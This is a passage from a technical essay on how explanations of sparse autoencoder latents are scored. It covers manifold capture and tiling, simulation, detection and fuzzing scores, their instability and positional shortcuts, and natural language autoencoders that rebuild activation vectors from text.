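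### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, ask what it would mean for an SAE to represent a manifold well. Suppose the manifold fits inside a flat subspace with $k$ dimensions. A circle has $k=2$, and the character-count curve has $k$ of about 6. The SAE captures the manifold, to within an error $\varepsilon$, if one fixed set $S$ of at most $k$ latents can rebuild every point $x$ on it:

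$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon .$$

Under capture, the same few latents are active all along the manifold, and their activations change smoothly with position, like coordinates.

In the other two regimes, shattering and dilution, the SAE uses many more latents than there are dimensions. In shattering, each latent is active on its own patch of the manifold and hardly overlaps with the rest, so moving along the manifold switches one latent off and the next one on. In dilution, several redundant latents are active at every point, in overlapping sets that shift gradually, and no small set accounts for the whole manifold. Bhalla and colleagues treat both as forms of tiling.

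To produce the regimes artificially, they mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. They then trained SAEs that allowed from 3 to 25 latents to be active at once. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about 4 active latents. With fewer, the SAE split the shapes across unrelated latents, and with many more it diluted them.

The researchers next studied layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, where prompts that varied one quantity at a time gave a circle for weekdays, a line for temperature, a helix for years and a bowl-shaped surface for colours. They trained SAEs of five designs on this layer and analysed those with a fraction of variance explained (FVE) above 0.85. FVE is one minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the true vectors, so these SAEs rebuilt the activations fairly well. For each manifold, the researchers picked latents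 one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Averaged over manifolds and designs, the explained variance kept rising well past $k$ latents, which is the pattern called dilution.

Most of the SAEs learned some latents for the last digit of the year and others with information about the decade. Together these can identify a year, much as written digits do. But a latent for years ending in 7 is active on 1977, 1987 and 1997, which are separate points on the curve rather than one continuous stretch. If the curve were a helix that made one turn per decade, this latent would respond along one side of the coil.

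The count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku look tidier than this. The two studies used different models and kinds of dictionary, and very different dictionary sizes (10 million latents versus 32,768 or 65,536), so it isn't clear whether the difference comes from the quantity being represented or from the method.

### Grading the pieces

Suppose an idealised latent's activation peaks at 50 characters and falls evenly to zero at 35 and 65. Half of the test tokens come from text with regular line breaks, with every count from 1 to 150 equally common. The other half come from text on which the latent is inactive. The explanation is "active for counts of about 40 to 60", and the simulator predicts one fixed value inside that range and zero outside it. Simulation scoring gives this explanation 0.94 and the vaguer "text with regular line breaks" 0.28.

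That result is sensible because the better explanation is true and specific, but such an explanation may be hard to find. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of latents that were "vaguely about newlines and linebroken text", and could not tell them apart by browsing the examples that activated them. The differences became clear only on artificial text with controlled line widths. An explainer that receives only the top-activating excerpts would have the same difficulty, and the researchers suspect that better automatic labels would have sped up their work. The more specific explanation also scores higher for the year latents. If half the test tokens are years, with their last digits evenly distributed, and a latent is equally active on all years ending in 7 and inactive on everything else, "years ending in 7" scores 1 and "years" scores 0.23.

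Simulation scoring can also give a high score to a single explanation of the whole count curve. Unlike the weekday circle, this curve has two ends, so it can be laid out along a line without distant counts overlapping. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a regression that predicts the count from the activation vector, and it explained 98.5% of the variance in the count. The probe's output is the projection onto a single direction, so it can serve as a scalar target for scoring. The explanation "the number of characters since the last line break" would score about $\sqrt{0.985} \approx 0.99$ against it if the simulator counts correctly. But a model that kept its counts on a perfectly straight line could give the same score, so the score does not measure how the curve bends.

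Capturing the curve with a fixed set of latents that act as coordinates would not help either. Each label would describe one axis of the curve's subspace, and the score a true description of the shape could get would again depend on the choice of axes.

### Exchanging the directions

With tiling, each of the ten count latents could have an accurate label and a high score. These scores would not show whether the ten latents form one ordered curve, because the curve can change while every score stays the same.

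Suppose five latents have the triangular response described above, with peaks at 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 characters. Their directions lie in a plane, each 30 degrees from the next. Only one latent is active at each peak, so the reconstructed vector there points in that latent's direction. Now suppose we swap the directions of the second and fourth latents without changing the encoder.

| Peak count | Explanation | Score | Direction before | Direction after |
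|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | "about 10 to 30" | 0.94 | 0° | 0° |
| 35 | "about 25 to 45" | 0.94 | 30° | 90° |
| 50 | "about 40 to 60" | 0.94 | 60° | 60° |
| 65 | "about 55 to 75" | 0.94 | 90° | 30° |
| 80 | "about 70 to 90" | 0.94 | 120° | 120° |

Before the exchange, the vector for 20 characters is 30 degrees from the vector for 35 and 90 degrees from the vector for 65. Afterwards the two angles are swapped, so the curve no longer keeps similar counts together. The encoder still computes the same activations on every token, so the explainer receives the same examples, the simulator makes the same predictions, and the scores don't change.

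The average over the five latents stays at 0.94, and any other summary of the individual scores is also unchanged. The same is true of scores that don't use a correlation. SAEBench, a common set of tests for SAEs, has a language model guess which pieces of text activate a latent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the score as the share of these guesses that are correct. This score is calculated only from the guesses and the true answers, without using the directions $d_i$.

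One objection is that the altered SAE no longer reconstructs the model's activations, so a check on reconstruction would expose the exchange. That is true of this example, but one can change the model along with the SAE. Imagine a second model whose activation vectors are those of the first after multiplication by an invertible matrix $P$, and adjust the SAE to match:

$$\phi' = b_d + P(\phi - b_d), \qquad W' = WP^{-1}, \qquad d_i' = P d_i .$$

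The encoder now computes $WP^{-1}P(\phi - b_d) = W(\phi - b_d)$, so every latent has the same activation as before. If the SAE reconstructed the first model perfectly, it also reconstructs the second perfectly. If the latents' directions are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), we can choose a $P$ that swaps any two of them. The two models then have different curves, equally good SAEs and identical scores for every explanation.

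A more practical objection is that readers can put the labels in order themselves, since 40 to 60 comes between 25 to 45 and 55 to 75. This works for counts because everyone knows the order of numbers. But readers are inferring the arrangement of the latents from that order, and in the altered SAE the inference would be wrong. Adding "and this latent points in a similar direction to the one for 25 to 45" to an explanation changes none of the predictions about when the latent is active, so it doesn't affect the score, whether it is true or false.

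Some experimental evidence supports the weak link between directions and scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while holding either the directions or the encoder weights that determine when latents activate at or near random starting values. These SAEs reached 0.87 on an automated interpretability score, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The experiment changed more than the directions, because the encoder still learns when the directions are fixed, and one version let the directions drift somewhat from their starting values. Still, latents can get explanations that score well even when their directions weren't learned freely.

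### A simulator that cannot count

A low score for a count latent may have nothing to do with geometry. To use the explanation "about 40 to 60", the simulator has to know how many characters have gone by since the last line break. Suppose it miscounts by the same amount on every token in the idealised test:

| Explanation | Counting error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "about 40 to 60" | none | 0.94 |
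| "about 40 to 60" | 5 characters | 0.81 |
| "about 40 to 60" | 10 characters | 0.52 |
| "about 40 to 60" | 20 characters | 0.00 |
| "text with regular line breaks" | irrelevant | 0.28 |

With an error of 20 characters, about four words, the accurate explanation scores below the vague one, so a researcher choosing by score would discard the accurate one.

Small language models count characters badly. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested open models on counting how often a letter occurs, and models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave one fixed answer, usually "1". *CharBench* (2025) found that counting accuracy depended more on how many times the character occurred than on tokenization, which people often blame because a model receives "strawberry" as a few chunks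 rather than ten letters.

Tokens don't make counting impossible in principle. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of times a character occurs in a text is the sum of its occurrences in the separate tokens, so a model could store one number per token and add them up. The same is true of line length. If the last line break is token $s$ and token $z_i$ has $\ell(z_i)$ characters, the count at token $t$ is

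$$c_t = \sum_{i=s+1}^{t} \ell(z_i).$$

Claude 3.5 Haiku approximates this sum by using an average token length of about four characters and correcting for longer and shorter tokens.

The three studies of character counting concern letters in strings rather than positions in lines, and the models near 33% are far weaker than today's best. A simulator that can run code could compute $c_t$ exactly. The simplest remedy is to print the count next to each token in the simulator's prompt. If the score then rises, the simulator caused the low score, not the explanation. Even then, the score won't reach 1, partly because the model's own count is imprecise. Probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to recover it were typically off by about five characters. Inserting the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in code diffs, also diverted the attention of some counting heads and disrupted the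 model's line breaks.

Printing the counts fixes the arithmetic and nothing else. The five latents in the exchange example already had a simulator that counted perfectly.

### Grouping the latents first

If single latents are the wrong unit, one remedy is to group the latents that belong together and explain each group. Engels and colleagues did this for weekdays by clustering latents that pointed in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this need not work in general, because latents that capture a manifold may be nearly perpendicular, and latents that tile distant parts of it need not point the same way. The members of a group instead share a pattern in when they are active.

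Their method borrows the Ising model from physics, originally a description of magnets. It reduces each latent to $s_i = 1$ if active and $-1$ if not, and fits the probability of every on-off pattern $s$ as

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly latents $i$ and $j$ depend on each other after accounting for the other latents. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if one tends to exclude the other. Like a positive coupling, a negative one is evidence of a shared manifold, because under shattering the latents of one manifold are active on different inputs. The method looks for groups with strong couplings of either sign, then uses PCA to check that a group's activations have only a few main directions of variation.

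Bhalla and colleagues also identify the regime by averaging the signs of the couplings over all pairs in a group. An average near $+1$ in a small group indicates capture, one near $-1$ in a large group indicates shattering, and one in between in a large group indicates dilution. Suppose that among the ten count latents only neighbours have positive couplings and all other pairs have negative ones. Nine of the 45 pairs are neighbours, so the average is $(9-36)/45 = -0.6$, which would put Claude's count curve nearer to shattering than to dilution.

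In a test on nine latents, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature, the Ising couplings clearly separated the groups. A simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, also separated them clearly. Similarity of direction and the Pearson correlation between activations did not. Run without labels on a whole SAE, the method recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate groups. It also found a manifold that nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

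This is encouraging, but nine latents is a small test, and years are not among the reported recoveries. Bhalla and colleagues call such after-the-fact grouping "a workaround, not a solution". The groups can be no better than the underlying tiling, and latents with mixed responses make the couplings less clear. Groups also separate least cleanly in the dilution regime, where Bhalla and colleagues place current SAEs.

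They go further, writing that inspecting a latent in isolation "will fail to recover any meaning, or worse, hallucinate a spurious one". That seems too strong, because "about 40 to 60 characters into the line" is a real and useful meaning, even though it doesn't describe the curve.

Grouping also leaves open what the simulator should predict. If it still predicts each latent's activation, the directions don't affect the score and the exchange argument applies as before. Predicting a single number for the whole group could be worse. In the example with five latents, the activations add up to the same total at every count from 20 to 80, because each latent's activation rises by as much as its neighbour's falls. The total would show that a token's count was in that range, but not which count it was.

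### One quadratic number per latent

A different approach is to build the grouping into the dictionary. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, replace the SAE's linear latents with quadratic ones. Up to a choice of axes, the activation of such a latent is a weighted sum of squared projections,

$$z = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \lambda_j\,(v_j \cdot x)^2,$$

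where the $v_j$ are perpendicular directions, the $\lambda_j$ are weights, and $r$ is the latent's rank. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct all the products of pairs of entries of $x$ instead of $x$ itself. In the version that the researchers favour for finding manifolds, each latent combines a small selection of simpler ones, and training chooses the selection. A latent of rank 2 can cover the plane of a circle by itself, so there is no need to search for its partners afterwards.

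But its activation is still one number, and for a circle that number keeps little or nothing of the position. Put a point at angle $\theta$ on a circle of radius 1 in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$. Then

$$z = \lambda_1\cos^2\theta + \lambda_2\sin^2\theta = \frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{2} + \frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}{2}\cos 2\theta .$$

If the weights are equal, $z$ is constant around the circle, so the latent indicates that the input is on the circle but not where. If the weights differ, $z$ varies, but $\cos 2\theta$ repeats every half turn, so opposite points have the same value. Any continuous one-number code must give the same value to at least one pair of opposite points. This one does so for every pair because squaring gives $x$ and $-x$ the same activation.

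An open curve can retain more information about position. If the count curve's projection onto some direction is always positive and grows with the count, the square of that projection also grows with the count, so it still encodes position. But nothing in the training favours such a direction. The sparsity penalty is lowest when a latent's values concentrate around a single level, so it favours latents that stay constant over a structure in the data.

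The position is still available in the separate projections $v_1 \cdot x, \dots, v_r \cdot x$, before the latent squares and adds them. Dooms and colleagues use these projections to show what their latents represent in Qwen 3.5, a small open model, by plotting activation vectors along three of a latent's directions and looking at the shape. In one plot, uses of the word "drug" lie between coffee, smoking and alcohol. A simulation score for that latent would test only the predicted value of $z$, so it would measure how well an explanation predicts when the latent is active and how strongly, but not whether it describes this arrangement correctly.

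The subspace that latents span together may also be more dependable to explain than any single latent. Dooms and colleagues trained autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. Individual latents agreed by 15 to 50%, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% at similar strengths. Bhalla and colleagues found something similar across their five SAE designs, where individual directions matched poorly but the coordinates that the latents jointly gave to a manifold matched well. An explanation of one latent's activations may therefore describe something that the next training run doesn't reproduce, even when the manifold reappears.

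## Yes-or-no scores: detection and fuzzing

Simulation scoring takes too much compute for an SAE with millions of latents, so large studies mostly use simpler tests. In these tests, a language model called the scorer reads an explanation and answers yes or no instead of predicting a number for every token. EleutherAI introduced the two best-known tests, detection and fuzzing, in July 2024, and Paulo and colleagues developed them further in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

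In detection, the scorer reads an explanation and several short passages, and answers for each passage whether the latent is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer answers whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The markers are sometimes around the tokens on which the latent is active and sometimes around other tokens. For the latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the correct answer in detection is yes for "please don't stop here" and no for "the bus stop is closed". In fuzzing, the correct answer for "please don't stop here" is yes if "stop" is marked and no if "here" is marked.

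Balanced accuracy, a common summary of the answers, is the average of the scorer's accuracy on true yeses and its accuracy on true noes. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and so does answering yes every time.

Paulo and colleagues also propose two scores in which no model gives an explicit answer. Surprisal scoring measures how much better a language model predicts a passage $x$ after reading the explanation $z$ than after reading a filler text $\tilde{z}$ ("Various unrelated sentences"):

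$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z}).$$

Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the explanation and each passage into vectors, then measures how similar each passage's vector is to the explanation's. In both cases, the score is the probability that a passage where the latent is active gets a higher value than one where it is inactive.

### Cost and agreement with simulation

The table gives the cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each, mostly with the open model Llama 3.1 70B. It also gives each score's rank correlation with simulation scores over 800 explanations and with human ratings of 81 explanations.

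| Score | Cost | Agreement with simulation | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | not reported | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Simulation is cheaper when one prompt lists a whole text, but that method requires token probabilities, which the providers of the best closed models do not release. Researchers who depend on those models have to send one prompt per token, which costs about 30 times as much as fuzzing or detection.

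Fuzzing agrees best with simulation because both depend on which tokens are active, but the two can still disagree badly. One latent, explained as responding to web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The simulator had to predict which part of the address activates the latent, whereas the fuzzing scorer only had to recognise that the marked text was an address. Another latent, explained as responding to linking verbs, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The explanation identified the right kind of word but not the contexts in which those words activate the latent.

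Besides citing cost, Paulo and colleagues argue for yes-or-no tests on the grounds that a latent is zero on almost every token, so most of the variation in its activations comes from whether it is active at all. This holds for the idealised weekday latent that peaks on Monday and is weaker on Sunday and Tuesday. On text where weekdays are rare, predicting the three-day average of 0.75 for each of those days and zero elsewhere accounts for about 95% of the variance. The remaining 5% is the difference between Monday and its neighbours, which comes from their distance on the circle.

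### From one number to one bit

Yes-or-no tests get rid of the correlation, since it is enough to count correct answers. But the unit's output and the scorer's answer are still single values, and narrower ones than before. For a passage with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the true answer in detection is

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \max_t f_i(x_t) > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is still the activation of one latent, and the test keeps only one bit of it.

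Suppose a latent is active on all seven weekday names, and compare two explanations of it: "days of the week" and "days of the week, in order on a circle". In detection, a scorer given either explanation should answer yes for the passage "her flight leaves on Thursday" and no for "her flight leaves at noon". In fuzzing, it should answer yes if the marked word is "Thursday" and no if it is "flight". Both explanations should lead to the same answer on every other item too, because the clause about the circle does not change which words are weekdays. The clause therefore does not raise the score, and a false clause, such as "in alphabetical order on a straight line", would score just as well. The true clause could even lower the score if it leads the scorer to accept a passage about circles.

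The latent that is active only on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday shows what these tests do reward. Its detection score depends heavily on the passages that should get a no:

| Explanation | Noes without any weekday | Noes with the other four days |
|---|---|---|
| "days of the week" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "days of the week, in order on a circle" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "Monday" | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "Sunday, Monday and Tuesday" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
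| "Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, strongest on Monday" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Random passages rarely mention a weekday, so the usual test resembles the middle column, where the vague explanation gets a perfect score. EleutherAI suggested taking the "no" passages from those that activate latents with similar directions, which would be closer to the right-hand column. This is a better test of precision, and the first to use the latents' directions, though only to choose the passages. The last two rows have equal scores in both columns, although simulation would give a higher score to the explanation that adds "strongest on Monday" if the simulator turned it into suitable numbers.

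A geometric clause in an explanation can raise the score if it changes one of the scorer's answers. Mistral 7B's circle of days includes "weekend", so an explanation that mentions points between the days might lead the scorer to correctly mark that word as a yes. But a plain list of the seven days plus "weekend" would raise the score just as much without describing any geometry.

Surprisal and embedding scores are a little different, because any extra words change the probabilities and vectors they are based on. Adding "in order on a circle" would probably move both scores slightly. Adding "in random order on a circle" would probably move them by a similar amount, because the change would reflect how well the words match the test passages.

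Yes-or-no scores work less well for character counts than for weekdays. A passage of 32 tokens has roughly 128 characters, so in text with 80-character lines it usually includes every count from 1 to 80. A latent for counts of about 40 to 60 is active somewhere in almost every such passage, so detection can't separate its accurate label from "text with regular line breaks". Fuzzing can, if the wrong markers are in the same kind of text. For the idealised latent that peaks at 50 characters, with one token marked per passage, "about 40 to 60" covers 21 of the 29 active counts and scores 0.86, while the vague label scores 0.50. If the wrong markers are in text without line breaks, the accurate label still scores 0.86, but the vague one scores 1.

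Yes-or-no questions can test geometry, even with only one bit per item. For example, enough questions like "Is Monday's vector closer to Sunday's than to Thursday's?" would reveal the order of the days. Detection and fuzzing don't detect the days' circular arrangement because their questions are about when one latent is active.

### Several descriptions of one activation

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) relaxes a different assumption, that each unit needs only one description. PRISM describes neurons and latents that respond to several unrelated things. It collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster. A neuron might get separate descriptions for personal experiences, quantities and indefinite articles.

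PRISM checks a description by comparing the unit's average activation on generated texts that match it with its average activation on control texts. The score is the probability that a matching text activates the unit more than a control text does. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single explanations. This comparison favors PRISM, because taking the best of five raises the score even for bad descriptions. With descriptions taken from other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. Each neuron's own five descriptions also averaged 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's explanations.

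PRISM checks all five descriptions against the same scalar activation. It is designed for cases where several things can cause one number to rise, not for a single property, such as a circle, that needs several numbers to represent. The descriptions "days of the week" and "days of the week, in order on a circle" should lead to much the same test texts, unless the second prompts the text generator to write about circles.

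*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* also computes a polysemanticity score by embedding a unit's five descriptions with a separate language model and averaging the cosine similarities of all pairs. Five descriptions that each name a weekday would come out as very similar. But the score compares only the wording of the descriptions, so it would be the same if the model under study represented the days in scrambled order.

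### The same explanation on different examples

A better score would still have to measure any gain from geometry reliably, and existing scores can vary widely for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben and colleagues randomly drew ten of the 100 passages that most strongly activated each latent. They had a language model explain the latent from these ten, scored the explanation, and repeated the process five times.

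One latent in the small model Pythia-160M responds to algebra. Its five explanations were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.964, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. A latent for formal and technical writing had somewhat more varied explanations, with an average similarity of 0.883, and their scores ranged from −0.316 to 0.707.

Detection gave most latents a similar score, and the small differences between them mostly did not recur in the next draw. The algebra latent's detection score, 0.65 in all five draws, therefore looks better than it is. The researchers measure the reliability of the scores with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents, and call anything below 0.5 poor. The table gives the values for Pythia-160M and a larger model, Apertus-8B.

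| Score | New draw of examples | Explanation reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.86 / 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.82 / 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 / 0.16 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

The low values for reworded explanations under fuzzing are a particular problem for testing a geometric clause. If a paraphrase with the same meaning can change which latents score well, a change in scores after adding "in order on a circle" might come only from the new wording.

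The swings in simulation scores are partly shared by all latents. Averaged over about 240 latents in Pythia-160M, the scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. In Apertus-8B they were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Independent noise would largely cancel out in averages over this many latents and would not produce the same pattern in a second model. Something about each draw probably affected every latent, perhaps how strongly the chosen passages activated the latents or the order in which the scorer received the passages.

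Scoring a plain explanation on the fifth draw and a geometric one on the third could therefore produce an apparent gain of about 0.6 even if the two explanations were equally good. Scoring both on the same passages would remove the variation that is common to both scores.

### Scoring well without the explanation

A stable score can still come from something other than the explanation. Chen examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents with their explanations and scores. For 500 latents in GPT-2 small, the passages on which a latent is active are 17 tokens long, and activation usually peaks at the ninth token. The correct markers therefore nearly always include the centre of the passage, while the markers in the other passages almost never do.

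This makes it possible to do very well without reading either the explanation or the text. A rule that says yes whenever the centre token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. If the centre is marked in a share $q_+$ of the true yeses and a share $q_-$ of the true noes, the rule's balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(q_+ + 1 - q_-\big).$$

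It is exactly 0.5 when the two shares are equal. Chen proves more generally that if the markers follow the same distribution in both kinds of passage, no rule based on the markers alone can beat 0.5. He suggests building fuzzing tests this way but has not tried it.

The figure of 0.979 depends on which version of the scoring code produced the markers. Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to infer the version and rebuild the markers from the code. If the markers in the true noes were instead placed uniformly at random, the rule would reach 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically clear. A rule that only counts the markers reached 0.969, and that score does not depend on where the markers fall in the true noes.

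There is also little evidence that the language models used the centre shortcut. Only 16 items per model had a marker pattern that pointed to the wrong answer, and the models mostly answered those correctly. So the models may well have used the explanations to reach 0.838, but the score alone is not enough to show this.

For a cleaner test, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. He used simulation rather than fuzzing here, so the scores are correlations. Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers, scored 0.331 with the real explanations of 49 latents and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The best rule that used the same position for every latent scored 0.015. The gap between real and shuffled explanations is much better evidence that the explanations matter than a high score on the Neuronpedia passages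 would be.

Training a model to do the scoring makes the problem worse, because the model can learn the shortcuts. Chen trained a small model on the Neuronpedia passages to predict which tokens activate a latent. It scored 0.526 on new latents, and the same model trained without explanations scored 0.438.

### What a test of a geometric clause needs

These results suggest a fairly specific design for testing whether a geometric clause improves an explanation. Let $e$ be the plain explanation, $e^+$ the same explanation with the clause, and $S_k$ the score on draw $k$ of the test items. The average gain over $K$ draws is

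$$G = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[S_k(e^+) - S_k(e)\big].$$

Each draw has to use the same items for both explanations. The draws should also be large. If an explanation's true accuracy is 0.85 on both the true yeses and the true noes, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.08 from chance alone with ten of each, and about 0.025 with 100 of each.

A third explanation should contain a false clause of similar length, such as "in scrambled order on a circle". If the false clause raises the score as much as the true one, the gain comes from the wording. In detection and fuzzing, a scorer that follows the explanations literally would show zero gain from either clause in every draw.

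A score that does respond to geometry would also need a baseline measured without the explanation, to account for both shortcuts in how researchers build the items and what the scorer already knows. A language model asked to arrange the seven days without any explanation would probably put them in calendar order anyway. A high score for "in order on a circle" would then be weak evidence for the explanation unless it clearly beat that baseline. Arrangements that the scorer would not guess, such as a scrambled order of days in a model that actually represented them that way, would make a stronger test.

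## Natural language autoencoders: scoring text by the vector it rebuilds

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all test an explanation against the activations of a single unit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) score a text against a whole activation vector. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. The verbalizer receives an activation vector and writes a text about it. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the better the text scores.

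Simulation scoring compares a predicted number with a target number. Here the target and the reconstructor's output are both vectors, and the comparison uses the distance between them. A text that specifies where an input lies on a circle or a curve can therefore, in principle, earn credit for it.

### From vector to text and back

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt in which the activation vector replaces one token's embedding (the list of numbers that normally represents that token at the model's input). It then writes up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which ends at the layer the vector came from, reads this text, and a learned linear map turns its activation on the final token into the rebuilt vector.

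Let $h$ be an activation vector, $z$ a text that the verbalizer writes about it, and $\hat{h}(z)$ the vector that the reconstructor builds from $z$. Training minimises the average squared distance

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2 ,$$

and the team reports the result as the FVE, the measure that Bhalla and colleagues used for SAEs,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

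where $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation vector. Always answering with $\bar{h}$ gives an FVE of 0, so this score has an explanation-free baseline built in.

The researchers first scale every vector to length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is $2(1-\cos)$, the form used in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). It runs from 0 for a perfect reconstruction to 4 for a vector that points the opposite way. Rescaling discards the vector's overall length but keeps the angle on a circle and the circle's radius relative to the rest of the vector.

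A verbalizer writes nonsense if it has never received an activation vector in place of a word, so the team began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model would be "thinking" about where each snippet broke off. The team then trained both parts on pairs of activation vectors and these summaries, which typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In joint training, the reconstructor learned by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes texts with a smaller reconstruction error more likely. A penalty for drifting from the warm-start style helped keep the texts readable. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.

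Nothing in the loss requires the text to be true, or even to be English, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out themselves.

### What a correct angle is worth

Suppose the weekday circle lies in some plane. Let $P$ be the projection onto that plane and $Q$ the projection onto everything perpendicular to it. Squared distances add up across perpendicular directions, so the error and the variance each split into a part inside the plane and a part outside. If $s$ is the plane's share of the total variance, then

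$$\text{FVE} = s\,\text{FVE}_P + (1-s)\,\text{FVE}_Q, \qquad \text{FVE}_P = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P(h-\hat{h})\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P(h-\bar{h})\rVert^2},$$

with $\text{FVE}_Q$ defined in the same way.

If $s = 0.02$, going from no information about the day ($\text{FVE}_P = 0$) to a perfect angle ($\text{FVE}_P = 1$) raises the FVE by 0.02. A slightly better description of the topic could raise it by the same amount. The 0.02 figure also assumes that every token in the test set is a weekday. If only one token in a thousand is a weekday, and the total variance is no smaller, the gain is at most about 0.00002.

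Reporting $\text{FVE}_P$ itself, on tokens where the feature is present, fixes this. The table gives its value for the idealised circle of seven equally common days, assuming the reconstructor maps each text to the average position of the days it covers. The values for true texts are averaged over those days, and the two false texts are incorrect descriptions of a Wednesday.

| Text | FVE in the plane | Contribution to full FVE |
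|---|---|---|
| "a day of the week" | 0 | 0 |
| "a day from Monday to Friday" | 0.13 | 0.003 |
| "Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday" | 0.56 | 0.011 |
| "Wednesday" | 1 | 0.020 |
| "Thursday" (false) | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| "Saturday" (false) | −2.80 | −0.056 |

This ranking is sensible because more specific true texts score higher, a near miss gets some credit, and a distant miss scores lower than no explanation. The score also doesn't depend on the choice of axes, since rotating them within the plane leaves every squared distance unchanged. A simulator predicting two coordinates would need someone to specify which axis peaks on Monday, but the reconstructor doesn't because it has already learned where the model represents Monday.

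However, the same text can score differently with different reconstructors. Suppose the verbalizer names the right day only half the time and otherwise picks one of the other six at random. The best reconstructor then maps "Wednesday" to a point in Wednesday's direction, but only 0.42 of the way out from the centre. A true "Wednesday" now scores 0.66 instead of 1, because the reconstructor was also trained on false ones.

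The researcher has to choose the plane without using the NLA, for instance by PCA on separate activations. The directions to include depend on the claim being tested. On prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}", Gupta and colleagues found the weekday circle in the second and third PCA directions of Llama-3.1-8B, while the first mostly encoded the clock time. An FVE restricted to the first direction would test whether a text gives the right hour, and one restricted to the other two would test the day. Differences between days made up 96% of the variance in the weekday plane, so a text that gave the right day but didn't account for the small shifts within each day would score about 0.96 there.

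The score also depends on which layer the NLA reads. The NLAs for Claude read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, whereas the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared in layer 2. If a shape is no longer present in the layer that the reconstructor rebuilds, describing it cannot raise a text's score.

### Stating a position and stating a shape

The single word "Wednesday" received the full score of 1 in the table. The word specifies a position, but not that the days form a circle or that Wednesday lies next to Tuesday. The reconstructor supplies that information. It was trained on many texts about Wednesdays paired with the vectors they described, so its weights now map the word to the right point. A lookup table with one vector per day would score equally well.

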